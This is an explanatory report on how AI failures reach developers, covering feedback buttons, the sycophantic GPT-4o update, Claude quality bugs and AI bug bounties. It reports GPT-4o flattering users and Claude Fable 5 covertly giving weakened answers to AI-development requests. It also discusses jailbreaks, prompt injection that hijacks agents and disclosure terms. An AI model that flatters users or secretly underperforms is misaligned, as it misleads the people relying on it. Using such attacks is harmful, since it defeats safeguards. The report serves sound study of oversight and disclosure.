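Be My Eyes began as an app that let blind people ask sighted volunteers for help. In March 2023 the company started working with OpenAI on an AI alternative that used GPT-4 to describe photographs and answer questions about them. The company said it wanted to be "slow and measured" and improve the tool with the blind and low-vision community (Tech.eu, *Be My Eyes is collaborating with OpenAI’s GPT-4 to improve accessibility*, 2023).

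Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the tool between March and early August, when the company renamed it Be My AI. By then the company had feedback on more than 10,000 sessions, according to Be My Eyes' *Introducing*. It began to expand the trial on August 14. OpenAI reported that 16,000 people were requesting an average of 25,000 descriptions a day by September.

These testers could reach the developer much more directly than people who posted about Whisper on GitHub. They were using the tool for its intended purpose, and Be My Eyes was collecting their feedback and working with OpenAI on the product. The small first trial also gave the companies time to make changes before thousands of people depended on the tool.

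OpenAI said that the pilot helped improve the tool's safety and user experience, and concluded that the tool could greatly benefit Be My Eyes' 500,000 blind and low-vision users. Both companies had an interest in that conclusion. Their figures measure participation, which is a poor guide to how many errors the testers found or OpenAI fixed. A session that received good feedback may also have contained a mistake the tester could not notice. Be My Eyes was unusually well placed to find such mistakes because its existing sighted volunteers could compare a sample of photographs with their descriptions if the testers agreed.

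Such a partnership depends on the developer choosing a community and an organisation that can speak for it. Blind users of other apps, or people with aphasia whose speech Whisper transcribes, have to find another way to report problems.

### What an accessible report would require

Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues wanted to challenge and correct results by giving feedback directly. Similar research cited in the study found that deaf and hard-of-hearing people checked sound-recognition alerts with hearing people they trusted, and that giving feedback on the alerts made them feel more in control.

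A feedback button is useful to a blind person only if a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud, can identify it. A form that asks for a marked-up screenshot would exclude many blind users even if a screen reader could identify every button. People with aphasia might find a long written form difficult, so short questions in plain language would help. Letting them answer by voice could help too, but if the developer transcribed the answers with a model like Whisper, the transcripts might contain new errors.

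Disabled users may also lack the technical details that developers ask for. Someone using Be My AI reaches OpenAI's model through another company's app and may not know which version of the model produced a description. If the user agreed, the app could automatically attach the model version, the photograph and the description to a report. A sighted reviewer could check the description against the photograph without asking the user to explain what was wrong. But the user would have to trust the company with the photograph, and might not know what else was in it.

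## Feedback buttons, usage data and complaints on social media

Few people who run into a failure write a formal report. They are more likely to press a thumbs-down button, give up on the conversation or complain on X, and the developer has to work out from these traces what went wrong.

### What each signal records

Clicking thumbs-down takes a second, so developers can collect huge numbers of these ratings, but each one shows only that a user disliked a response, not whether it was false, rude or just too long. The ratings also depend on users noticing problems, and someone who believes an invented court case may well give the response a thumbs-up.

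Written feedback contains more detail. Claude Code users can type /feedback and describe what happened, and Google directs people who find jailbreaks to similar options inside its products. Feedback can also give engineers a conversation to examine. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company limits engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that nobody has submitted as feedback. Engineers may therefore lack the conversation they need to investigate a complaint made only on Reddit.

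In an A/B test, the developer gives some users a new version of a model and compares them with users who still have the old one. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two side-by-side answers people prefer, and how they use the product. If users are assigned at random, any large difference between the groups is probably due to the version. But the test covers only what the developer measures, and a small trial may include hardly anyone from a minority.

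Usage data can be misleading without comments from users. After Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code in March 2026, it added several notices telling people they could raise it again. Most kept the new default, but users also told Anthropic they would rather start with the more intelligent setting and lower it for simple tasks. Those who complained may have been a minority, but many people never change a default even when they dislike the results, so keeping it doesn't necessarily mean they were satisfied.

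Developers can also use software, often another language model, to search conversations for signs of trouble. It can find failures that users didn't notice or were too unwell to report. But someone first has to decide what it should look for, and in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet looking for psychological distress.

On forums, staff can ask questions and learn how people use a product. After Anthropic explained Claude Code's decline in April 2026, a user in a Hacker News thread started by mfiguiere objected to how one of the changes was meant to work, apart from its bug. The change was supposed to discard old reasoning when someone returned to a session after an hour, but this user often left sessions idle for hours or days and expected to resume with everything intact. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts as bcherny, replied that resuming a very long session could mean reprocessing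 more than 900,000 tokens. A thumbs-down could not have conveyed that disagreement. But most people who post on Hacker News are programmers, and staff usually can't see the conversations behind their complaints.

### How a serious failure can vanish in an average

Suppose a model fails in 20% of conversations with speakers of a small language, who account for 0.1% of all conversations. Out of a million conversations, 1,000 come from these speakers and 200 of those fail, which adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

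If 5% of conversations already fail for other reasons, the developer sees an increase from 5% to 5.02%. Even if the model stayed the same, the failure rates in two samples of a million conversations would differ by more than 0.02 points about half the time, just by chance. Thumbs-down data would show even less. If users press the button for one failure in 50, the 200 failures produce four thumbs-downs.

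The failure is obvious when a developer looks at the speakers separately, because their failure rate jumps from 5% to about 25%. A hundred of their conversations would be enough to show it, but a developer that samples at random has to collect about 100,000 conversations to get that many. Dividing the speakers further by age or region would leave very few conversations in each group. Checking many groups also creates false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 groups if each check has a 5% chance of one.

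The developer also has to know which users belong to which group. Software can detect a user's language from the text, but it can't reliably detect a disability or an ethnic background, and many people wouldn't want it to. All 12 practitioners interviewed by Deng and colleagues had trouble getting some demographic information because of privacy and legal concerns. Choosing the groups was also hard. When one team that wanted users to audit its image search began to consider combinations of identities, "the demographics just blew up into a billion different categories".

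A developer can break failures down by software version, server or session length without using personal information. Such comparisons could have helped in both of Anthropic's investigations.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Breaking the figures down by group helps less when users in general like the faulty behaviour. This was part of the problem with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

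The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI considers such data useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. Someone who announces a rash plan may give a thumbs-up to praise and a thumbs-down to a sensible objection. A model trained on enough of these reactions will learn to praise.

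The update also included changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably made the sycophancy worse. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of a user also added to it.

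The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this because its measures included the same thumbs ratings OpenAI had used to train the model. The safety tests that could stop a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The remaining check was the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. They had doubts, but some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, so their doubts did not amount to a warning about sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead.

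OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

User feedback therefore probably helped cause the fault and also helped OpenAI discover it. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, which is a poor guide to whether the answer was good for them. OpenAI later wrote that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility.

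### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting that Claude's answers had got worse. By late August, developers were sharing examples on Reddit, X and YouTube, including broken code and contradictory answers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic eventually found three bugs, all in the systems that run its models rather than in the models.

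| Bug | Effect | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 |
| Wrong server settings | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to 28 for the Opus models, to September 2 for Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | Claude could overlook the most likely next token | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Late August to September 4 for Haiku 3.5, to September 12 for Opus 3 |

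The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29 Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work between servers, which unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the routine change.

Counting requests made the problem look rarer than it was for users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request had carried the same independent 0.8% risk, a person would have had a 30% chance of encountering the fault after only about 45 requests. In fact the risk varied over time, and once a person's request had gone to the wrong server, the next ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a terrible experience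 while others saw nothing unusual.

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token and chooses among the likely ones. A shortcut for finding those likely tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and even turning on debugging tools could change the result. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug until engineers removed the workaround in August, because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

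Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If an evaluation checks only whether the finished program works, a session in which Claude made an error and then fixed it could get full marks, even though the user would have had to wait for the fix.

Privacy controls also slowed the investigation. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that the controls kept engineers from examining conversations they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. The controls protected everyone else who used Claude during those weeks, so removing them would sacrifice a lot of privacy for faster debugging. Letting users share a particular faulty conversation is a better solution, provided they know that sharing it matters.

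Anthropic found user reports particularly useful when they described specific changes, gave examples of unexpected behaviour or showed patterns across different uses. A Thai greeting in the middle of an English answer is easy to recognise and search for, whereas "Claude feels worse" could describe any of the three bugs or none of them. After removing the code that triggered the compiler bug for Haiku 3.5, Anthropic noticed user reports about Opus 3 that fitted the same bug, so it removed the code for that model too. It did the same for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

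### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The three changes behind Claude Code's decline six months later came at different times. On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning level from high to medium, and reversed this on April 7. On March 26 it introduced the bug that kept discarding Claude's earlier reasoning, and fixed it on April 10. On April 16 it told the model to write no more than 25 words between actions and usually no more than 100 in a final answer. It withdrew that instruction on April 20.

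Anthropic believes that the March 26 bug also made some people's usage allowances run out faster than expected, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. Anthropic stores recently processed text so that it doesn't have to process all of it again at each turn. The bug constantly removed old reasoning, which stopped the software from reusing the stored text.

Users supplied some unusually detailed evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, describes an analysis on GitHub that appears to be by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to the analysis, between late February and early March Claude went from reading several files before changing any code to making changes sooner, and it made more mistakes and needed more correction. The analysis linked this to less reasoning, the part of the explanation that Cherny disputed.

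The shift she measured began in late February, so its timing only partly fits the March 4 change. Something else may have contributed, such as a feature from early February that let the model decide how much to reason, though Anthropic did not list that feature among the causes.

In another complaint, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude Code was sloppy and repeated mistakes even though he had set its reasoning to the maximum. His setting ruled out the lower default as the cause, but the bug that made Claude forget its reasoning could have been the cause if it was active at the time. Developers need this kind of detail to separate overlapping faults, but few people think to include their settings in a complaint.

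The forgetting bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. Finding its cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic had also tested the instruction to write less internally for several weeks, but found its effect only when it ran broader evaluations during the investigation. As in 2025, specific reports from users helped Anthropic find the causes.

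Many users were angry about how long this took. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several of them accused the company of having "gaslit" them. Its executives had at first attributed the trouble to changes that Anthropic had already announced and had made partly in response to feedback. Those changes included the lower default, but they did not account for the bug.

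### False alarms

Some users will see unusually many failures even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose Claude fails at 10% of programming tasks and 100,000 people each give it ten tasks a day. On any day, about 1,300 of them will see four or more failures. Each could sincerely report that the model had become much worse, and more of them probably would if there were already rumours of a decline.

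A single complaint is weak evidence that a model's quality has changed. A sudden rise in complaints is better evidence, but publicity can also cause one. To tell whether the model has changed, someone has to give the old and new versions the same tasks many times. Users can rarely do this, because the developer controls which version they get and can change the software around the model without changing the model's name.

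Outside measurements can also conflict. Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec found a 47% drop in Claude's code quality, judged by defects, security problems and completed tasks. Another firm, Veracode, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The two firms measured different things, and Veracode's one-point gap between two models is weak evidence of a sudden decline in Claude Code.

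The most popular explanation in both years was that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. One blogger pointed out in *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) that the decline overlapped with new usage limits on August 28, and insisted that Opus 4.1 had got worse. At the time, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on its status page, listed resolved bugs only in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 and said that the company was still monitoring reports about Opus 4.1. Anthropic later confirmed that wrong server settings had affected Opus 4.1 for four days. The blogger was right that Opus 4.1 had a problem, but that bug may not explain the post's main example, in which Claude lost track of a long document.

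Anthropic denied the accusation both times. In 2025 it said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. The bugs it described fit that denial, since they were erratic and some produced obvious nonsense, which a deliberate attempt to save money would be unlikely to do.

The denial is less clear-cut for 2026. Users were right that Anthropic had deliberately reduced Claude Code's default reasoning, which saves computing power, and Anthropic acknowledged that demand had stretched its infrastructure. It said it made the change to shorten long waits and reduce token use, and it announced the change to users in a pop-up message. There is no good evidence that it acted secretly or to cope with a shortage of computing power, but outsiders cannot check a company's motives.

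Two months later, Anthropic did limit a model without telling the people affected. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. When Fable 5 detected a request about developing advanced AI, it would give a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping people who were likely to break its terms. After researchers protested, the company apologised and made the limits visible.

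Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, less than a third of the share in the small-language example. A researcher who complained about weak answers could easily have seemed to be having a run of bad luck. After this episode, a developer can't fairly dismiss suspicion of hidden limits as absurd. It doesn't show that the earlier denials were false, because it involved a different product and Anthropic had disclosed the limits, though obscurely.

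### How user reports fare inside companies

Even a convincing report may not get a developer's attention. All the practitioners Deng and colleagues interviewed in 2022 had involved users in looking for harmful behaviour, through interviews, group discussions, paid online tasks or reporting tools built into a product. Five had done so partly to get evidence that would persuade their colleagues. One said users' bad experiences worked much better than numbers at making business managers think about a product's harms.

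Others found that their companies wanted numbers. When one practitioner was asked what percentage of users thought a recommendation was bad, they could offer only "a complex story", which a product manager called distracting and counterproductive. The practitioner also described a vicious circle in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving a study of a marginalised group, but little existed because the company had never thought of the group as users.

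A majority vote can hide a harm to a minority, so an audit also has to keep the answers of a lone dissenter, which a company might discard in an ordinary labelling task. Someone then has to read people's explanations, and one practitioner didn't know how to find the most valuable ones among thousands of reports. Language models can now sort and summarise that many reports, but a summary that focuses on common themes could also leave out the dissenter's objection.

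Users' status matters too. Eight of the 12 said that companies give some users priority over others. One admitted that if a large group from a leading research institute and a single user from a community college raised the same concern, the business team would have to put the institute first. "It's all about [the] yelling power of the users," this person said. Anthropic's critics in 2026 included managers at AMD and Microsoft, whose complaints also reached the press. A speaker of Igala with an equally serious problem would have found it much harder to get noticed.

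Companies also have reasons to be wary of inviting criticism. One practitioner's team had users who looked for the worst output they could get and posted it on social media instead of reporting it. Another practitioner worried that giving testers too many details would help competitors.

The 12 volunteers all worked in the United States, mostly for large companies. They cared enough about the subject to take part, and teams with less interest in users' reports probably handle them worse. The interviews took place before chatbots had hundreds of millions of users, so some practical difficulties may have changed.

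### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to let interested users try some updates early, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

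OpenAI extended its tests, for instance by adding the mental health tests it announced in October 2025. Its promise to take testers' doubts more seriously is harder to check, since companies seldom announce that they have cancelled a release.

After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the faulty shortcut with an exact but slightly less efficient calculation. It also promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous checks on the systems that serve real users, and better tools for investigating feedback without compromising users' privacy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who thought the company relied too heavily on evaluations and wanted more unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically.

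The evaluations missed the problems again in 2026. That doesn't prove Anthropic broke its promises, because the new faults were in Claude Code rather than in the systems that run the models. But unit tests, Hearn's preferred remedy, would not have been enough either. The forgetting bug passed them too, because it appeared only after an idle hour, which the tests evidently did not cover.

This time Anthropic said more of its staff would use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the standing instructions, and to release changes more gradually if they might make the model less intelligent. It reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X, ClaudeDevs, to explain product decisions. When Anthropic revised the Fable 5 system card after the protests over hidden limits, the card's list of changes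 linked to a post from that account.

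## Bug bounties: what developers accept and what they exclude

A bug bounty is a programme that pays outsiders for reports of flaws within its scope, the published list of flaw types it accepts. Software companies have long used bounties to learn about security holes before criminals exploit them. A bounty report has an advantage over a thumbs-down or an angry post on X because someone at the company is assigned to read it.

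AI developers at first excluded their models' answers from bug bounties. OpenAI started a security bounty in April 2023 but asked people to report safety problems with its models on a separate form, saying that these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar, *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. But Anthropic had already been rewarding some of them by invitation, and that month it offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safety system it had not yet released.

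Developers now pay for reports of more kinds of flaw, but staff first check whether each report is in scope, try to reproduce the flaw, grade its severity and decide on a payment. The finder may then need the company's permission to publish.

### Which flaws are in scope

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports from outsiders. They chose the companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, so the sample includes developers of large models as well as firms that sell apps and data tools.

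The researchers could not find any reporting channel for 96 of the vendors (36%). 40% ran bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies.

Companies that provide models did better than the rest. Only 8% of them had no reporting channel, and 48% mentioned AI. But many people use a model through another company's app. If the app's maker has no reporting channel and doesn't say whose model it uses, users may not know where to send a report.

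Piao and colleagues also counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular AI flaws. The table shows six of these flaws. Model extraction means stealing or copying a model. Prompt injection means planting text, for example on a web page, that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
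| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives an acceptance rate of 17% for hallucination, but one acceptance in seven mentions is 14%. All these percentages come from small numbers. If one of the eight vendors that excluded jailbreaks had accepted them, the share in scope would have been 36% instead of 27%.

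A vendor may also accept reports of AI flaws that its policy doesn't mention. The policy of Cursor, a programming tool, didn't mention AI, yet the company fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. Without a stated policy on AI, people can't tell in advance whether a report is worth writing.

### Incidents that bounties don't cover

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them. Security attacks and a lack of capability or robustness, the technical categories closest to what vendors accept, made up 29%.

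Content problems were the largest group of public incidents in the paper. The paper describes them as most of the incidents, though a slightly different count in it gives 47%. The mismatch with the policies is still large. OpenAI, for example, accounted for 26% of the company mentions in misinformation incidents, and its policy at the time put such problems "strictly out of scope".

Some of the mismatch comes from the database, which relies heavily on news reports. Journalists can easily see a chatbot's false statement, but a company may fix a security hole without telling anyone. A successful bounty would also reduce the number of security incidents, so a low number doesn't show that vendors pay too much attention to security. The 5% is harder to explain in these ways. Bounties won't accept most reports of racist or false answers, however good the evidence is.

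### Current terms at five developers

The study's data end in August 2025, and some terms have changed since. OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in November 2026, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000.

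*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from around June 2026, describes the bug bounty terms at Google and Anthropic. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes those at Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

| Programme | What it accepts | Top reward | Access and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
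| OpenAI, security | Security flaws in its products | $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company secrets, ways around account restrictions | $7,500 | Public |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application, with a confidentiality agreement |
| Anthropic, biology | Universal jailbreaks that get answers to a set list of harmful questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation, with a confidentiality agreement |
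| Anthropic, cyber | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 that help with cyberattacks | Unpaid | Anyone, no agreement, publication at a coordinated time |
| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by AI systems, leaks of users' data, theft of models | $20,000 | Public |
| Meta | Security flaws, but not jailbreaks or harmful content | Nothing for jailbreaks | Public |
| SpaceXAI | Security flaws; problems with models go to an email address | Nothing for model problems | Anyone can email |

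Public programmes can have rules about publication too. Among the policies that mentioned AI, 56% included some, Piao and colleagues found.

OpenAI's safety programme goes furthest in covering flaws that are not conventional security holes. OpenAI launched it on March 25 for "AI abuse and safety risks" (OpenAI, 2026). It concentrates on agents, which are AI systems that act for the user, for instance by browsing websites. The programme covers attacks that hijack someone's agent and make it leak private information, as well as answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning.

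OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the programme and gives the example of one that only makes the model use rude language or return facts anyone could find with a search engine. It may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Most findings from the communities described earlier would fail this scope check. A universal jailbreak from a Discord group would qualify only for the biology programme, and only if it worked on the right subject. The Hausa speaker whose model recommended eating insecticide could show a direct path to harm, but might be unable to name a discrete remedy, since the model may need to learn more Hausa. A lawyer who found invented cases in an answer from Google's Gemini would be reporting a hallucination, which Google's programme excludes. A psychiatrist's report of a chatbot encouraging a delusion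 would fit none of the programmes in the table, unless OpenAI made an exception.

Since May 2025, Anthropic has had a route for reporting universal jailbreaks that other people have posted on forums and social media, if the jailbreaks reveal information related to biological threats. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic promised on the form to reply to successful submissions within seven days but didn't mention money.

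### Reproducing the flaw

When a report is in scope, someone tries to reproduce the failure. OpenAI's announcement requires hijackings of an agent, and the data leaks they cause, to work at least 50% of the time. It applies this threshold only to those failures, although the forum post treats it as a rule for every submission. According to the post, issues should generally be "consistently reproducible" under the programme's detailed rules, which allow less reliable ones if their impact is high and the researcher can show that they were not a fluke.

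According to the post, the 50% threshold is far too high. An attacker doesn't need a reliable method if failed attempts have no consequences. If 10,000 agents read a planted message that hijacks one in ten of them, about 1,000 people would be affected, but the flaw would fall well short of the threshold.

On the other hand, unreliable flaws are harder to fix because it is hard to tell whether a fix has worked. If an attack normally succeeds half the time and the developer has changed nothing, it will fail ten times in a row in only about one in 1,000 tests. If it normally succeeds 5% of the time, it will fail ten times in a row in about 60% of tests, and the developer would need to see about 135 failures in a row to be as confident that the fix had worked.

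An automated test can easily run 135 times, though, so this better supports asking researchers to measure a success rate than requiring a high one. Few ordinary users could measure it. The text Whisper invented would be especially awkward to report under such rules, because it appeared rarely and usually changed from one run to the next.

Piao and colleagues found that five vendors gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding certain AI flaws. Meta, for instance, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

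### Severity and payment

Once staff have reproduced a flaw, they decide how serious it is, which usually determines the reward. Microsoft publishes a table of severity levels for AI flaws, and three other companies in the study by Piao and colleagues had AI-specific ratings. Of the 33 bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other security flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

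Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. A developer that has boasted about its safeguards has a reason to call a jailbreak minor. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers before release. According to the essay, even FAR.AI finds that developers listen but dispute how severe its findings are. That is one organisation's experience, and the developers may sometimes have been right. But an outsider who disagrees with a grade has nobody else to ask. Anthropic and several other companies have begun to draft a common severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

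OpenAI's biology programme sets a fixed challenge, which leaves less room for argument. In the first version, which opened in April 2026, a single prompt had to get GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward and added GPT-5.6. The company still has discretion over smaller awards for partial success.

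The safety programme had rewarded six reports by about June 2026, according to the forum post, and the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. The maximum is $7,500, which SecurityWeek says is for reports that identify a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend a clear remedy.

By comparison, OpenAI's security programme rewarded 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. If the safety programme began when OpenAI announced it in March, it rewarded between two and three a month, which is reasonable for a new programme with a narrower scope. If it began in July 2025, as the forum post says, the rate was closer to one every two months.

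The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Alternatively, few people may have known about the programme, or OpenAI may have been strict about granting rewards to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejected or why. Knowing the number of rejections would help a lot, since six rewards from ten reports would mean something very different from six rewards from a thousand.

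A correct report can also earn nothing if the company already knows about the flaw. Anthropic tells researchers that it is working on a broader fix for one group of problems and will probably close new reports about them as duplicates. Under its policy, some risky behaviour is also the user's responsibility. For example, if someone lets Claude Code edit files without asking for permission, and other software then runs an edited file, Anthropic doesn't consider that a vulnerability in Claude Code.

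Outside buyers will pay for some of the jailbreaks that developers exclude. Mozilla's 0DIN bounty offers $500 to $1,000 for getting past the safeguards of listed models, including some from Amazon and Anthropic. It pays much less than the developers' biology programmes but covers more subjects. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels.

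### Permission to publish

Coordinated disclosure usually requires only a few months of secrecy, but the biology bounty programmes are stricter. Anthropic bars participants from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that a working jailbreak for weapons information should not be public. They object that the confidentiality agreements have no end date and can prevent a researcher from warning governments or other developers. Someone who reports a universal jailbreak to OpenAI under such an agreement may be unsure whether they can tell Anthropic, whose models could have the same flaw.

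They want agreements to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. This seems reasonable. The public would benefit from knowing that somebody broke a model's biology safeguards in May and that the developer fixed the flaw in June, and this information wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

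Some people avoid the programmes because of these terms. Hacker News users mostly criticised the GPT-5.5 biology bounty, and one user interested in the subject wrote that a confidentiality agreement was "a lot to ask". Others publish on X instead. Nobody knows how many capable people stay away, since those who complain online may not be typical.

Anthropic offers different terms for cyber jailbreaks. It announced a channel for reporting them in mid-2026, when Fable 5 returned to users after the US government's intervention over the model (Quartz, 2026). Anyone can submit a jailbreak through HackerOne without signing an agreement, publish it once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. The channel doesn't pay, so researchers have to choose between money and the freedom to publish, and they have that choice only for cyber jailbreaks.

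Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because it came under more outside pressure over them, not because they are less dangerous. The timing supports this view, but there is also a practical difference. If a cyber jailbreak helps someone find a hole in a program, the program's owner can patch it, whereas there is no such fix for published instructions for a biological weapon. That justifies keeping the instructions secret permanently, but it hardly justifies concealing that a jailbreak existed.

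Anthropic's terms for ordinary security flaws were also fairly open. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic (2026) asked researchers only to coordinate the timing of publication and said it would never try to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. It excluded problems with the content of prompts and answers, but welcomed reports of jailbreaks at a separate email address. Anthropic closed the policy in May 2026, when it moved reports to its bug bounty.

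### Reports sent outside a programme

Many companies direct people to report excluded flaws through an email address, a form or a button in the product. Piao and colleagues put eight vendors in this group, including OpenAI, which had not yet launched its safety bounty. The companies don't pay for these reports and rarely reveal who reads them.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the address its bug bounty gave for model problems. He attached screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company may have read the email and fixed the flaw without telling him, but to him that would have looked the same as being ignored. He also could not safely publish the jailbreak to get the company's attention.

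Google tells people to report jailbreaks from within its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe" or "Took a harmful action", or fill in a legal form explaining why the content was unlawful in their country. They got no confirmation after the thumbs-down and had no way to follow the report, and the form carried a warning that Google might take no action.

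These options suit a user who has seen one bad answer, but someone who has found a method that works on hundreds of questions has nowhere to describe it. Google's staff could perhaps work out the method from the conversation attached to the feedback, but only if they picked that conversation out from all the others.

Fear of lawsuits could help explain why companies don't reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill that would have limited liability for mass harm traceable to advanced AI. OpenAI withdrew its support after public criticism.

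This shows that OpenAI, like most large companies, cares about liability, but not that any developer has ignored a report because of it. A small or disorganised safety team would explain an unanswered email just as well. Ignoring a report also seems a poor legal strategy, because the sender keeps a copy and an automated reply proves that the company received it. Liability could more plausibly discourage a company from opening a reporting channel at all.

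### Whether excluded flaws can be fixed

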